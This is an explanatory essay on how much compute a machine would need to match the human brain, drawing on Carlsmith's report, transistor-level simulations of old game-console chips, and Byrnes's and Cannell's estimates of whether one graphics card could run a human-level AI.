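# Operations a brain performs and the compute a machine needs to match it

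## What is being counted, and for what purpose

Scientists and forecasters have tried since at least the 1950s to express the human brain's computing power in the units used for computers, most often operations per second. The mathematician John von Neumann published a figure in 1958, and the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later used their own figures to predict when computers would match people. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) reviews such estimates. Carlsmith wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, that wanted to know when AI systems might be able to do what people do. He initially thought there might be a standard way to understand a claim that the brain performs a certain number of operations per second, but came to doubt it.

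People confuse two quantities in particular: how much a brain physically does in a second, and the least computation needed to do what a brain can do. Both are measured in operations per second, and they can differ by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in either direction.

### Neurons, operations and tasks

The human brain contains around 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. When signals from other cells push the voltage across a neuron's outer membrane past a threshold, channels in the membrane open and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump is called a spike. It travels down a long fibre, the axon, whose branches end at synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There it can release chemicals that raise or lower the receiving cell's voltage. Modellers often represent the size of this effect with a single number, the synaptic weight, and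 learning consists partly of changes to these weights. Carlsmith calls the arrival of one spike at one synapse a "spike through synapse", and most estimates of the brain's computation start by counting these arrivals. The brain also uses other signals, including slow chemical messengers that diffuse through groups of cells, and neuroscientists do not know how much each contributes to thought.

The usual unit of computer work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in the machine's standard format, which resembles scientific notation. FLOP/s is the rate, in operations per second. A job of 3.6 trillion FLOP takes an hour on a machine running at one billion FLOP/s and 3.6 seconds on a machine a thousand times faster. Both machines finish the job, so a task requires a particular rate only if it has a deadline.

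Carlsmith's sample tasks have deadlines for this reason. One is to read a description of a complex software problem and write code that solves it within an hour. Another is to review a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* as well as an average referee would, within a week. A system performs a task in this sense if it produces suitable outputs for the inputs, whatever happens inside it, so questions about consciousness or personal identity are not relevant. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Rosa Cao, August 7, 2019*, the philosopher Rosa Cao treats choosing the relation between inputs and outputs as the first step, because nobody can tell which biological processes a model has to include until somebody specifies which outputs matter, under what circumstances and within what margin of error.

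AI systems also use computation at two stages, training and inference. Engineers create most current systems by machine learning, in which they run a network on many examples and gradually adjust its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total computation this process takes, and inference compute is what the finished system uses when it runs. Carlsmith cites an image classifier, ResNet-152, that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. Hardware that can run a system may therefore be far less powerful than the hardware needed to train it.

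### Six quantities

With these terms, six things that a number attached to "the brain" might measure come apart:

- (a) Physical events in the brain: how many spikes through synapses, or events of some other chosen kind, occur each second.
- (b) The cost of simulating those events: the FLOP/s for a model that reproduces the brain's parts and their interactions step by step.
- (c) The cost of running the brain's algorithms written directly for a chip: the FLOP/s for a program that follows the brain's methods but uses the chip's own arithmetic in place of modelled neurons.
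- (d) The minimum computation for the tasks: the fewest FLOP/s with which any possible program, known or unknown, could do them.
- (e) The inference compute of programs people can actually find.
- (f) The training compute and research needed to find them.

Far more ion channels open and close in a second than spikes reach synapses, so (a) has no definite value until someone chooses which event to count, and Carlsmith insists that the choice needs a reason. Converting (a) to (b) then requires estimating how many FLOP a machine needs for each event. Cao observes that reactions between proteins simply happen in a brain, without requiring any computation, while a computer that has to calculate them may need many FLOP. The number can also be less than one FLOP per event. If a large group of neurons carries a single variable, a model might track the variable and ignore the individual spikes.

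Much of what happens in a neuron only keeps the cell alive. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, Marblestone, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, separates the FLOP/s needed to capture everything a brain does, including this upkeep, from the FLOP/s needed to capture what matters for computation. This is one reason to expect (c) to be lower than (b). How much lower depends on what counts as the brain's algorithm, which is hard to settle.

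One set of inequalities does hold by definition: (d) is no greater than (b), (c) or (e). The simulation, the direct implementation and the program that people find are all possible programs, and (d) is the least that any possible program needs. Each of the other three is thus a sufficient budget, an amount that is enough for the tasks and so an upper bound on the minimum. The comparison assumes that all of them really do the tasks, to the same standard and in the same time. For brain simulations that is a large assumption. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet as of 2020 Carlsmith knew of no simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. By 2025, according to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, models reproduced specific behaviours of the worm,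 but which biological details a faithful model needs remained an open question. A cheap simulation that leaves out something essential gives no bound on anything. (Zanichelli and colleagues use the words differently: for them a "simulation" only has to match outputs, and a model that reproduces the internal dynamics is an "emulation".)

No such rule connects (e) with (b). A pocket calculator multiplies two ten-digit numbers in very few operations, while a simulation of a person doing the sum on paper would have to follow billions of neurons for a minute or more, so in this case (e) is far below (b). Where engineers know only a wasteful way to do a task, (e) may be above (b). Once people are able to build a brain simulation, (e) cannot exceed (b), because the simulation is itself a program that does the task. At present they lack the data to build one. Zanichelli and colleagues describe recordings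 of activity and maps of wiring from the same individual as exceptionally rare.

Quantity (f) differs from the others because it is a total and because part of it, the research, has no natural unit in FLOP. It depends on (e), since training a system means running it many times. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played about five million games against itself. But a program that takes little compute to run can be very hard to find, and nobody may ever find the program that attains the minimum (d). For a fixed set of tasks, (d) never changes, whereas (e) falls whenever somebody discovers a better method.

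### The old bridge

Carlsmith uses an analogy to explain what evidence from the brain can establish. Someone wants to build a brick bridge across a river and wonders whether there are enough bricks. The only bridge they can study is an old one nearby. If it is made of brick, they can count the bricks, and that number will be enough. If it is made of steel, they have to work out how many bricks can replace a given amount of steel, which gives the same kind of answer with more room for error. Neither method shows the fewest bricks a cleverer design would need. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, the minimum could be 90,000 or 900.

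The brain is one working system, not necessarily the most efficient one, and it does not compute in FLOP. Carlsmith estimates that 10^15 operations per second are probably enough to match it, but how much less would also be enough is unknown. Large estimates are easier to support than small ones because a single working example can show that an amount of compute is enough. Showing that a task requires a certain amount takes a lower bound, which is a proof that covers every possible program, including those nobody has written.

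Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, suspected that the slack is small. He argues in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* that a budget for all the tasks and inputs a brain can handle has to cover the most demanding one. A single task would therefore bring the minimum (d) close to (c) if the brain's method for it is within an order of magnitude or two of the best possible and uses a large share of the brain's resources. Christiano thinks at least one such task probably exists, because good algorithms are common. A computer of the 1960s, for example, probably sorted lists almost optimally. Some crude methods are also hard to beat. One can decide whether a logical formula with n variables can be true by trying all 2^n combinations of values. Programmers have found far faster methods for many formulas, but most computer scientists doubt that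 any method can do much better for all of them.

Carlsmith reports the argument without having investigated it. It has some force for the full list of things a brain can do, though Christiano does not name a task on which the brain is nearly optimal. It has much less force for a short list, such as only the tasks that a software company pays for. The brain's methods may not be near-optimal for any of those tasks, and (d) could then be far lower than any study of neurons would suggest.

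### Four meanings of "equivalent to the brain"

The question of how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge has no answer until someone says what the number is for. Carlsmith finds the same problem with "the FLOP/s equivalent to the human brain" and sorts its possible meanings into four groups.

The simplest meaning is the FLOP/s required to perform the tasks by any method. This is the minimum (d), and brains and existing AI systems give only indirect evidence about it. It is also of limited use to a forecaster. Computers can't perform the tasks until they reach (d), but even after they do, it is very uncertain when someone will write the program.

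A narrower meaning also requires the system to do the tasks in something like the way the brain does them. This brings in (b) and (c) and makes neuroscience more directly relevant, but it requires a standard for how similar the system must be. Suppose a program divides its work between two halves as the brain does between its hemispheres, but within each half uses the most efficient method possible, however unlike the brain's. If that program counts as brain-like, the answer again depends on the unknown minimum. Otherwise, the standard must require similarity at some level of detail between hemispheres and molecules, and any particular level looks arbitrary.

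The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the task a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical implementation of that algorithm. Using this distinction, one could require a machine to run the same algorithm as the brain and leave the implementation free. Carlsmith objects that even an engineered computer has several algorithmic levels, from logic gates up to whole programs, and nothing singles out one as *the* algorithm. Cao likewise denies that the brain's computations have a privileged description. Christiano proposed a check for any standard of this kind: applied to a chip that performs FLOP, it should count one FLOP for each FLOP performed. A standard that requires modeling every transistor fails, because the model needs many more operations than the chip performs. Nick Beckstead suggested requiring that every state of the program, and every transition between states, correspond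 to one in the brain. Carlsmith thinks something near this might work, but worries that the result would depend on which operations one treats as basic.

The third possible restriction is findability, which limits attention to systems that some process could produce, such as human engineering with given resources, a training procedure like today's, or a search resembling evolution. The resulting number is (e), and the process itself belongs to (f). Carlsmith prefers the version that counts the FLOP/s the first human-built systems to do the tasks will use, because it bears most directly on when those systems will arrive. This version raises hard questions about which research and training produce which abilities. The versions that refer to evolution are difficult even to define.

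The remaining group consists of analogies with engineered computers. "Operations per second in the brain" has problem (a), that an operation can be whatever the analyst treats as basic. "The FLOP/s it performs", taken literally, would count the places where the brain's physics adds or multiplies two numbers, but much of what matters in a brain may not be arithmetic, and expressing it in FLOP leads back to (b). A more promising version is the FLOP/s needed to match the most demanding useful task that an ideally skilled programmer could make the brain perform. It passes Christiano's check, since no programmer can get more FLOP/s out of a chip than the chip performs. But it leaves unclear what counts as programming a brain. If only teaching counts, the answer depends on how well people learn. If the programmer may adjust cells and synapses directly, the definition needs a rule to stop the work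 from turning the brain into a different machine, and Carlsmith has not tried to write one.

### What FLOP/s leaves out

A computer also has to store and move information. Christiano lists memory and communication as resources separate from the number of operations, and either can limit a machine before arithmetic does. Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that a language model usually writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and that the speed of each step depends mainly on how fast data can travel from memory and between chips. Between 2012 and 2022, the FLOP/s of NVIDIA's graphics processors, measured on 64-bit numbers, rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory capacity and the links between processors are also the bottlenecks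 in simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain. Marblestone notes that a brain keeps its long-term memory in the same place as its computation, while a conventional machine may need many extra operations just to locate and update what it has stored.

Carlsmith therefore assumes that a machine has enough memory and communication to keep its arithmetic units busy, so we can't tell from a FLOP/s figure alone which actual computer would be sufficient. The assumption also needs a limit on memory. With unlimited memory, a program could store the answer to every possible input in a giant table and do almost no arithmetic, and the minimum (d) would shrink to nearly nothing.

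## A game console simulated transistor by transistor

Nobody can yet measure how much more compute it takes to simulate a brain than to run its algorithms directly, because nobody knows the algorithms. Engineers can measure the difference for computers because they know how computers work. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a simple example in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), an essay on the hardware that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock ticks. It can also multiply them by simulating a pocket calculator's chip, transistor by transistor. The simulation gives the same answer, but it has to track thousands of transistors and wires as they change over time.

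Old game consoles let us put figures on this, because enthusiasts have rebuilt them in software at several levels of detail.

### The cost of one chip

The MOS 6502 is an 8-bit microprocessor from the 1970s. It ran the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical version ran Atari's VCS game console. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes how the Visual6502 team recovered its circuit. The team dissolved the casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope in 72 tiles, and traced the wires with software and by hand. This identified 3,510 transistors, which act as switches, and the connections between them. Another 1,018 transistors, which hold wires at a default voltage, did not show up in the photographs, so the team inferred them from the rest of the circuit. A program that computes the state of every transistor and wire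 from one clock cycle to the next can run the original Atari games.

The simulation produces about 1.5 GB of data on the chip's state per second, presumably per second of the chip's own time. The chip runs a million cycles a second, so that is 1,500 bytes per cycle. Its registers, which hold the numbers it is working on, total seven bytes. Between instructions, a programmer needs essentially only those seven bytes and the contents of memory to work out what the chip will do next.

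The same gap appears in the operation counts. At about 1 MHz, a simulation that updates each of the 3,510 transistors once per cycle makes 3.5 billion updates a second. The 6502 takes two to seven cycles to carry out an instruction, such as adding two 8-bit numbers or copying one from memory, so it completes about 140,000 to 500,000 instructions a second. The simulation therefore makes 7,000 to 25,000 transistor updates per instruction. The ratio would be higher still per floating-point operation, because the 6502 has no floating-point instructions and needs a long routine to do the work of one.

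Even these ratios are too low, since one update takes the host (the machine running the simulation) many operations. The program has to fetch the states of a transistor and its neighbours from memory, work out the new voltages, and repeat this until the voltages settle. Carlsmith cites a simulation that ran the 6502 at 1 kHz, a thousandth of its normal speed, on a computer with a clock of about 1 GHz. The host therefore used about a million cycles for each cycle of the 6502, or nearly 300 per transistor. Carlsmith compares only clock rates here. According to the account he quotes, the host is perhaps two million times as fast as the original, presumably because a modern processor does more in each cycle. That would make the overhead about two billion. Jonas and Kording's optimised simulator also ran at 1,000 cycles a second. At that speed, simulating ten seconds of a game, as they did for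 each one, takes about three hours.

### Cheaper and dearer copies of a console

An emulator lets one computer run software written for another. Most emulators reproduce what a console's instructions do without simulating its transistors. The main processor of the Super Nintendo, released in 1990, is a 16-bit descendant of the 6502 and ran at about 3 MHz. Byrnes, summarising a 2011 Ars Technica article, reports that a programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful emulator struggled to make it run in real time on a 3 GHz PC, whose clock is a thousand times faster. By the same account, good-enough emulators ran on 25 MHz PCs in the 1990s, generally with patches for particular games.

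The 25 MHz figure looks too low. ZSNES, a popular Super Nintendo emulator known for running well on weak machines, came out in 1997. Ars Technica's *"Super ZSNES" is a stab at a modern SNES emulator* (2026) gives a 233 MHz Pentium II as an example of how slow a chip could be and still run some games at full speed. With that figure, the comparison looks like this:

| What the program reproduces | Speed of the simulated machine | Host's clock | Host cycles per simulated cycle |
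|---|---|---|---|
| Some Super Nintendo games, roughly | 3 MHz | 233 MHz | about 80 |
| The Super Nintendo, almost exactly | 3 MHz | 3 GHz | about 1,000 |
| The 6502, every transistor | 1 kHz (normally 1 MHz) | 1 GHz | about 1,000,000 |

The hosts differ in how much they do per cycle, so the last column is only good to about an order of magnitude.

Byrnes also mentions *Pong*, the 1972 arcade game. Its circuit consisted of logic chips wired together, with no processor or program. A simulator called DICE reproduces such early games transistor by transistor, and in 2011 even the fastest PC could not run its version of *Pong* in real time. A program written from scratch to play the same game has to move a ball and two paddles, check for collisions and keep the score, perhaps 60 times a second. Apart from drawing the picture, this takes thousands of operations a second, which a home computer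 of the late 1970s could easily do.

### Where the overhead comes from

Some of the extra work is tracking state that has no effect on the result. While the 6502 copies a number from memory, transistors in its adder may switch too, and the simulation computes their voltages even though nothing will use the sum. An emulator that works instruction by instruction tracks only the seven bytes of registers within the chip.

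Short time steps multiply the compute needed. An instruction-level emulator can jump from the start of one instruction to the start of the next, while a transistor-level simulation has to compute every cycle in between, often in several rounds until the voltages settle. The near-exact Super Nintendo emulator, bsnes (later renamed higan), falls between the two. According to *emulation accuracy* (2017), on the website of mGBA, another emulator, bsnes is slow partly because it is accurate to each clock cycle and keeps switching between the console's parts.

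The emulator has to switch between the console's processor, sound chip and video chip because it simulates them in turn, while the real chips all run at once. Similarly, thousands of transistors can change together in a real 6502, but an ordinary program updates them one after another. This lengthens the running time but adds few operations beyond the switching itself. A host with enough parallel units could recover most of the lost time. A slowdown measured by comparing clock rates therefore reflects both a shortage of parallel hardware and extra computation. Only the extra computation matters for a brain estimate in FLOP/s, because such estimates assume that the machine can keep all its arithmetic units busy.

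The rest is accuracy that most users do not need. According to mGBA, ZSNES was very inaccurate, but many people found it good enough because most popular games ran well. Speedrunners, who race to finish games, could not accept any inaccuracy. Exactness is also hard to define and harder to check. The bsnes developer explains on near.sh that 100% compatibility meant that testers had tried every commercially released game and he had fixed every bug they found. A fault that no game had triggered could still be there. Carlsmith's sample tasks are more like playing the game than matching every pixel. A review of a scientific paper can be good without being the one a particular referee would have written, so a machine that does the task may be able to leave out much of what makes one brain differ from another.

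### The same count on a graphics processor

Carlsmith's name for estimating a brain's FLOP/s from its parts is the "mechanistic method": count the relevant events and budget some number of FLOP for each. He tries it on a machine whose capacity he knows. NVIDIA's V100, a graphics processor (GPU) from 2017, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock of about 10^9 cycles per second. Someone who did not know how it worked might budget one FLOP per transistor per cycle:

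2 × 10^10 transistors × 10^9 cycles per second = 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

The chip can perform about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the count is 200,000 times too high. Simulating the physics inside each transistor would take far more compute still. Carlsmith sees this as a reason to think that counts of spikes and synapses may greatly exceed what the brain's tasks require.

He does not turn it into a discount, though, because without knowing how a V100 processes information, he sees no way to adjust the method to give 10^14 instead of 2 × 10^19. The ratio also can't simply be carried over from one machine to another. It was around 10^4 for the 6502, even counting 8-bit operations in place of FLOP, and is more than ten times that for the V100.

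Carlsmith adds that a count at the wrong level can also be too low, if a model at that level could not do the task at all. For example, simulating only the 3,510 transistors visible in photographs of the 6502 would take less compute than including the 1,018 inferred ones. But the simulation would not work, because many of the wires would never return to their default voltage. The Visual6502 team knew that the photographs were missing something because they knew how such circuits work. Someone mapping a brain has much less of this knowledge to fill the gaps with.

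### Complete data without the algorithm

Simulating the instructions that the transistors carry out, instead of the transistors themselves, reduces the work from about a million host cycles per simulated cycle to about 80. Jonas and Kording tested whether the standard methods of neuroscience could discover this kind of higher-level description. Jonas explains in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* that neuroscientists cannot test their methods of analysis without the right data, and cannot tell which data would be useful without tested methods. For the 6502, researchers have complete data and already know how the chip works, down to its registers and adders and the cycle in which it fetches, decodes and carries out an instruction. Jonas and Kording recorded the simulated chip as it started *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and analysed the recordings as if they came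 from a brain.

The first analysis used an algorithm that groups cells by their connections. It sorted the transistors around three of the registers into several types, such as those that store a state and those that invert a signal. These groups matched real differences in role. But all 3,510 transistors are physically the same type, and the grouping did not help explain how the chip executes a program.

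Next, the researchers damaged the chip to learn what its parts do, much as neurologists learn from patients with brain injuries. They forced each transistor in turn to stay on, then checked whether the console still drew the first frame of each game. Doing this to any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while for 1,565 others it made no difference. Another 186 were necessary for exactly one game. These transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that aren't specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to call one of them a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

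A simulation that left out all 1,565 apparently useless transistors would save less than half of the computation, and the games might fail after the first frame. Removing individual transistors therefore saves far less computation than an emulator does by replacing whole groups of transistors with a single instruction.

Neuroscientists plot tuning curves to find out what a neuron in the visual system responds to. Jonas and Kording made similar curves for transistors, counting each switch from off to on as a spike and plotting a transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel most recently sent to the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to certain brightness levels. The researchers present five of these and know from the circuit that none is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. They suspect that the apparent tuning reflects different stages of the game.

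Another analysis reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six underlying signals. Some followed the chip's clock, and one followed the line that switches between reading memory and writing to it. Both findings are correct, but Jonas and Kording could recognise them only by comparing the six with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew.

They suggest three things that would have helped: experiments that made the chip repeat a single computation, methods that search for hierarchical structure, and above all better theories. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the study had all the data it needed and lacked only a prior account of which structures do which jobs. The experiment does not quite prove this, because it covered only three games, mostly while they were starting up, and only the methods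 then in common use. It does show that complete wiring and complete recordings can be enough for a perfect simulation without revealing the algorithm.

*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) defines reverse engineering as a faithful compression of a system, which excludes simply storing a simulation of the whole system. Someone with only the list of transistors can run *Donkey Kong* in simulation at a thousandth of its proper speed. To write a fast emulator, they also need to know what the instructions do, which a programmer can look up in the manual for the 6502 processor.

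Training can also produce a program that needs less compute, even if nobody understands how the original works. Carlsmith cites work by Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained an artificial neural network to imitate a detailed model of a single neuron. The network ran about 2,000 times faster than the model, and nobody had to work out what the neuron computes. The researchers still needed the slow model to produce examples, and they had to decide which inputs and outputs the network should match. This kind of training replaces the problem of understanding the original with the problem of searching for a program that imitates it, and the resources used in that search count toward creating a system.

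### How far a brain resembles a chip

Chips are a favourable case for this argument because their designers work hard to make physical detail irrelevant. Rosa Cao told Carlsmith that digital computers gain speed and reliability by ignoring most of what happens inside them, so all that matters about a transistor's voltage is which side of a threshold it falls on. Brains evolved without any such goal. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that evolution adds complexity rather than simplifying, and that there are good reasons for the added complexity.

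A brain may therefore compute with physical effects that a chip designer would suppress. Carlsmith quotes an example from the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, in which an analog circuit adds two numbers on a single wire because electric currents sum when they meet, whereas a digital circuit needs an adder built from many transistors. If neurons rely heavily on effects like this, much of the compute used to simulate them reproduces computation that matters, and a better program could not eliminate it. Jonas and Kording also advise scepticism about generalising from processors to brains, because a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor and a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. Still, they see little reason to expect their methods to work better on a brain.

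The best reply is that brains tolerate noise. Molecules move at random and cells die, yet people go on reading and talking. If a skill depended on the exact state of every molecule, nobody could exercise it twice. Most microscopic detail must therefore be irrelevant to the skill, even though no designer made it so. This shows that some simpler description of the brain would take less compute to run, but not how much less. Carlsmith reports that various experts think noise might set an upper limit on the computation needed to do what a brain does, but he was not sure how to identify the limit and did not try.

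Redundancy might allow a larger reduction in compute. The neuroscientist Markus Meister suggested to Carlsmith that one neuron is probably too noisy to carry a variable reliably, which would explain why the brain devotes so many neurons to each one. Silicon would not need this repetition. Carlsmith also cites Wärnberg and Kumar (2017), who report that the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons stays within a space of about ten dimensions. If ten variables could stand in for thousands of neurons, the reduction would be comparable to that from simulating instructions instead of transistors. However, six signals also summarised much of the 6502's activity, and nobody could run a game from those six. Jonas and Kording note that recordings from a few games leave out much of what the chip can do. Recordings from brains may have the same limitation, because the tasks that laboratory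 animals perform are usually simple.

The ratios for chips are also based on counting the smallest parts, and most brain estimates do not go down to that level. Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 operations per second are enough rests largely on counting spikes through synapses, and does not follow individual ion channels or proteins. How much more compute can be saved depends on whether a synapse is more like a transistor or an adder. Replacing the 6502's transistors with instructions reduces the compute by a factor of thousands, but replacing an adder saves almost none because the host still has to do the addition. Byrnes's case for a human-level system on one graphics card relies partly on synapses being closer to transistors.

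## Byrnes's case for a human-level system on one graphics card

Byrnes has tried to estimate quantity (c), the compute needed to run the brain's algorithms if they were written directly for a chip, although nobody yet knows what those algorithms are. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he gives a 75% probability that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023, with an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card, is enough to run a human-level AGI at human speed. He gives an 85% probability that one high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 will be enough to run such a system at a fifth of human speed or faster.

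Byrnes's "human-level" system has to do science as well as John von Neumann did. He asks what it will take to run such a system three years after the method becomes widely known, when engineers have had time to make it efficient, rather than what the first one will need. He therefore claims both that (c) is small and that (e), the inference compute of programs people can find, falls to about the same level within those three years.

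On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median of 108 forecasts was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for an AI on a par with people, measured five years after its first demonstration. This is far above Byrnes's ceiling of 10^14 FLOP/s. He suspects that the gap comes partly from definitions, since the Metaculus test is much easier than his. A huge language model might pass it by brute force, using far more compute than a program built on the brain's methods would need.

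Whether a human-level system needs a cluster of thousands of GPUs or only one GPU matters for regulation. Governments might be able to monitor a few such clusters, but by early 2023 people had bought about 130,000 RTX 4090s, apparently mostly for gaming at home.

### Fewer events, and one operation for each

Byrnes applies Carlsmith's mechanistic method to spikes through synapses, but with lower numbers:

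| | Carlsmith | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 to 10^15 | about 10^14 |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 to 1 | closer to 0.1 |
| Spikes through synapses per second | 10^13 to 10^15 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| FLOP for each | 1 to 100 | 1 |
| FLOP/s | 10^13 to 10^17 | 10^13 to 10^14 |

Byrnes traces the figure of 10^15 synapses partly to a talk in which the neuroscientist Henry Markram gave a number without explaining it, and partly to a calculation that rounded up several numbers. It also gave every neuron thousands of synapses, which is right for the pyramidal cells of the cortex but not for all neurons.

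Choosing one FLOP per event has a larger effect. Byrnes supports this choice with a simplified model of how pyramidal cells might work, in which synapses sit in clusters of ten along the cell's branches. A cluster sets off a local spike only if all ten synapses receive input at once. A program can represent this with a logical AND within each cluster and a logical OR between clusters, which should take much less than one FLOP per synapse. Byrnes strongly suspects that synapses also do other things, so the model makes one FLOP per event plausible but does not establish it.

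A computer engineer who commented on the essay would count a multiplication and an addition instead, to apply the synaptic weight, which changes the total very little. A researcher who writes as Davidad gives a much higher estimate of 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, because he thinks each compartment of a neuron has around ten variables that interact in complicated ways and change about 100 times a second. With 10^14 synapses, this comes to 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range. Most of that compute is for learning and memory, and Davidad says his figure would be a lot lower for inference alone.

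Byrnes has to account for learning because he thinks a real AGI must keep learning while it runs. In 2024 he guessed, without offering a measurement, that learning matters for fewer than 1% of spikes through synapses, which would remove most of the extra compute learning needs.

He then divides by about 100 because the machine would not have to simulate neurons, and he acknowledges that he gives no justification for this factor. His examples of the pocket calculator and the Super Nintendo, added in December 2025, show that such reductions in compute exist, but not how large the reduction would be for a brain.

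Byrnes's claim that one graphics card is enough does not depend on the factor of 100. Before the division, the top of his range is 10^14 FLOP/s, and the RTX 4090 performs 8.3 × 10^13, which is close enough for an estimate this rough. Dividing by 100 lowers the requirement to between 10^11 and 10^12 FLOP/s, well within the card's capacity, which is why he calls 10^14 very conservative. Davidad's figure is 10^15 FLOP/s even after the division, twelve times what the card can do.

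Byrnes expects some further savings. An AGI does not need functions such as smell, but he thinks omitting them saves only a factor of two or so. Evolution has also had little time to adapt brains to science. He regards the cerebellum, which contains half of the brain's neurons, as a massive workaround for slow nerve signals, a problem chips do not have. Some people expect engineers' designs to remain less efficient than the brain for a long time because evolution tuned it in such detail. Byrnes replies that a small team could probably find the important settings by trial and error.

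The physicist Anthony Aguirre defended a higher estimate on Metaculus, based on the brain's energy use. Erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, called the Landauer limit, and Aguirre would be surprised if evolution had not come within a couple of orders of magnitude of it. The brain's energy use would then imply far more computation than a count of spikes does. Byrnes answers that an axon spends energy along its whole length only to move a bit, which erases nothing. A typical spike in the cortex uses at least ten billion times the energy of one erasure, and he does not believe that it does millions of FLOP of unavoidable work.

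### How much an adult has stored

Byrnes argues that an adult has learned far less than 100 terabytes (TB) of information, so the number of synapses is the wrong basis for estimating how much memory a human-level program needs. A brain has about 10^14 synapses, and storing one byte for each would take 100 TB, the memory of about 4,000 RTX 4090 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each.

Byrnes bases his estimate of how much the cortex stores on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He guesses that engineers could compress it to about 100 GB, and that it would still contain 100 times as much as any person knows about grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip, entomology and so on. A person's knowledge of this kind would then take up about 1 GB. Brain scans and studies of injuries suggest to him that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores such knowledge, so the whole cortex would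 hold at most about 10 GB, or one bit for every thousand synapses. As a check, he calculates that someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also accumulate 10 GB, and that rate seems rather high to him.

The brain might use so many synapses for so little information because synapses perform calculations as well as store information. If a thousand different calculations need the same fact, the brain may need a thousand synapses to hold it. In the visual cortex, hundreds of thousands of small patches each process part of the scene, and each patch probably has to learn to detect edges on its own. An artificial network can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. But the visual cortex is only 18% of the neocortex (the outer layer that makes up most of the cortex), and Byrnes has no similarly simple explanation for most of the rest.

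One commenter objected that the estimate is nearly circular because it assumes that a 2022 language model already stores everything human-level language requires. Byrnes replied by asking what the missing hundreds of gigabytes would contain. That is a fair question, but being unable to list what is missing is weak evidence that the model already stores everything required.

In June 2024 Byrnes conceded that his 10 GB limit was shaky, after another reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimates that the books' text would take about 3 GB if well compressed, but Peek also memorised phone books, which compress badly, and may have remembered more than the words. Byrnes now prefers a limit of 100 GB.

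The card can read about 1,000 GB per second from its memory, enough to go through 10 GB of knowledge 100 times a second or 100 GB ten times a second. Byrnes thinks 100 times a second is very likely enough for thinking at human speed, though he has no tight argument for it. The card could not actually go through 100 GB ten times a second, because its memory holds only 24 GB and the rest would have to come from the PC's main memory or disk over a much slower link.

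Byrnes kept his probabilities of 75% and 85%, saying he had already allowed for errors of this size. With 100 GB, however, more depends on his suggestion that most memories are dormant at any moment. In his example, Bob looks at a painting and does not notice that it resembles a silly drawing from eighth grade until Alice mentions the drawing. If Bob's brain checked everything he knew against the painting several times a second, he would not need the reminder. A program that, like Bob's brain, left most of its knowledge dormant could keep that knowledge in slower memory until something pointed to it.

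### Sparse activity on dense hardware

Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the efficiency of brains and chips, accepts 10^14 synaptic events a second as a reasonable estimate but objects to comparing it with the card's rated speed. A GPU reaches that speed only when it multiplies large tables of numbers in which every entry affects the result. Most pairs of nearby neurons have no connection, so a program that stored the brain's wiring as full tables would have at least 10^15 entries, mostly zeros. Updating them 100 times a second would take 10^17 operations per second, a thousand times Byrnes's ceiling.

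Cannell also objects that one card can't read from memory fast enough. GPUs are fast largely because they fetch a number once and use it many times, for example on many inputs at once. A single mind has one stream of input, so the card would use each connection strength once per step and then have to fetch it again for the next step. Cannell estimates that this requires reading about one byte per operation, or 10^14 bytes a second. One card reads 10^12 bytes a second, so it would take 100 cards.

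A commenter on *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI* attributes the imbalance to geometry. A flat chip's capacity for arithmetic grows with its area, while the bandwidth of the connections that carry its data grows only with its width. Doubling the width therefore quadruples the arithmetic the chip can do but only doubles its bandwidth.

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimates that a single GPU from 2021 has enough compute to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but less than a thousandth of the memory needed. He assumes that each synapse stores about five bits, for a total of about 60 TB. Holding the network would take about 1,000 GPUs, but they could run 1,000 copies of it together, because they can use each number they fetch from memory for every copy. In the discussion of *Brain Efficiency*, he estimates that the GPUs would use about a megawatt, or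 one kilowatt per copy, and says that knowledge of the algorithms is what is missing.

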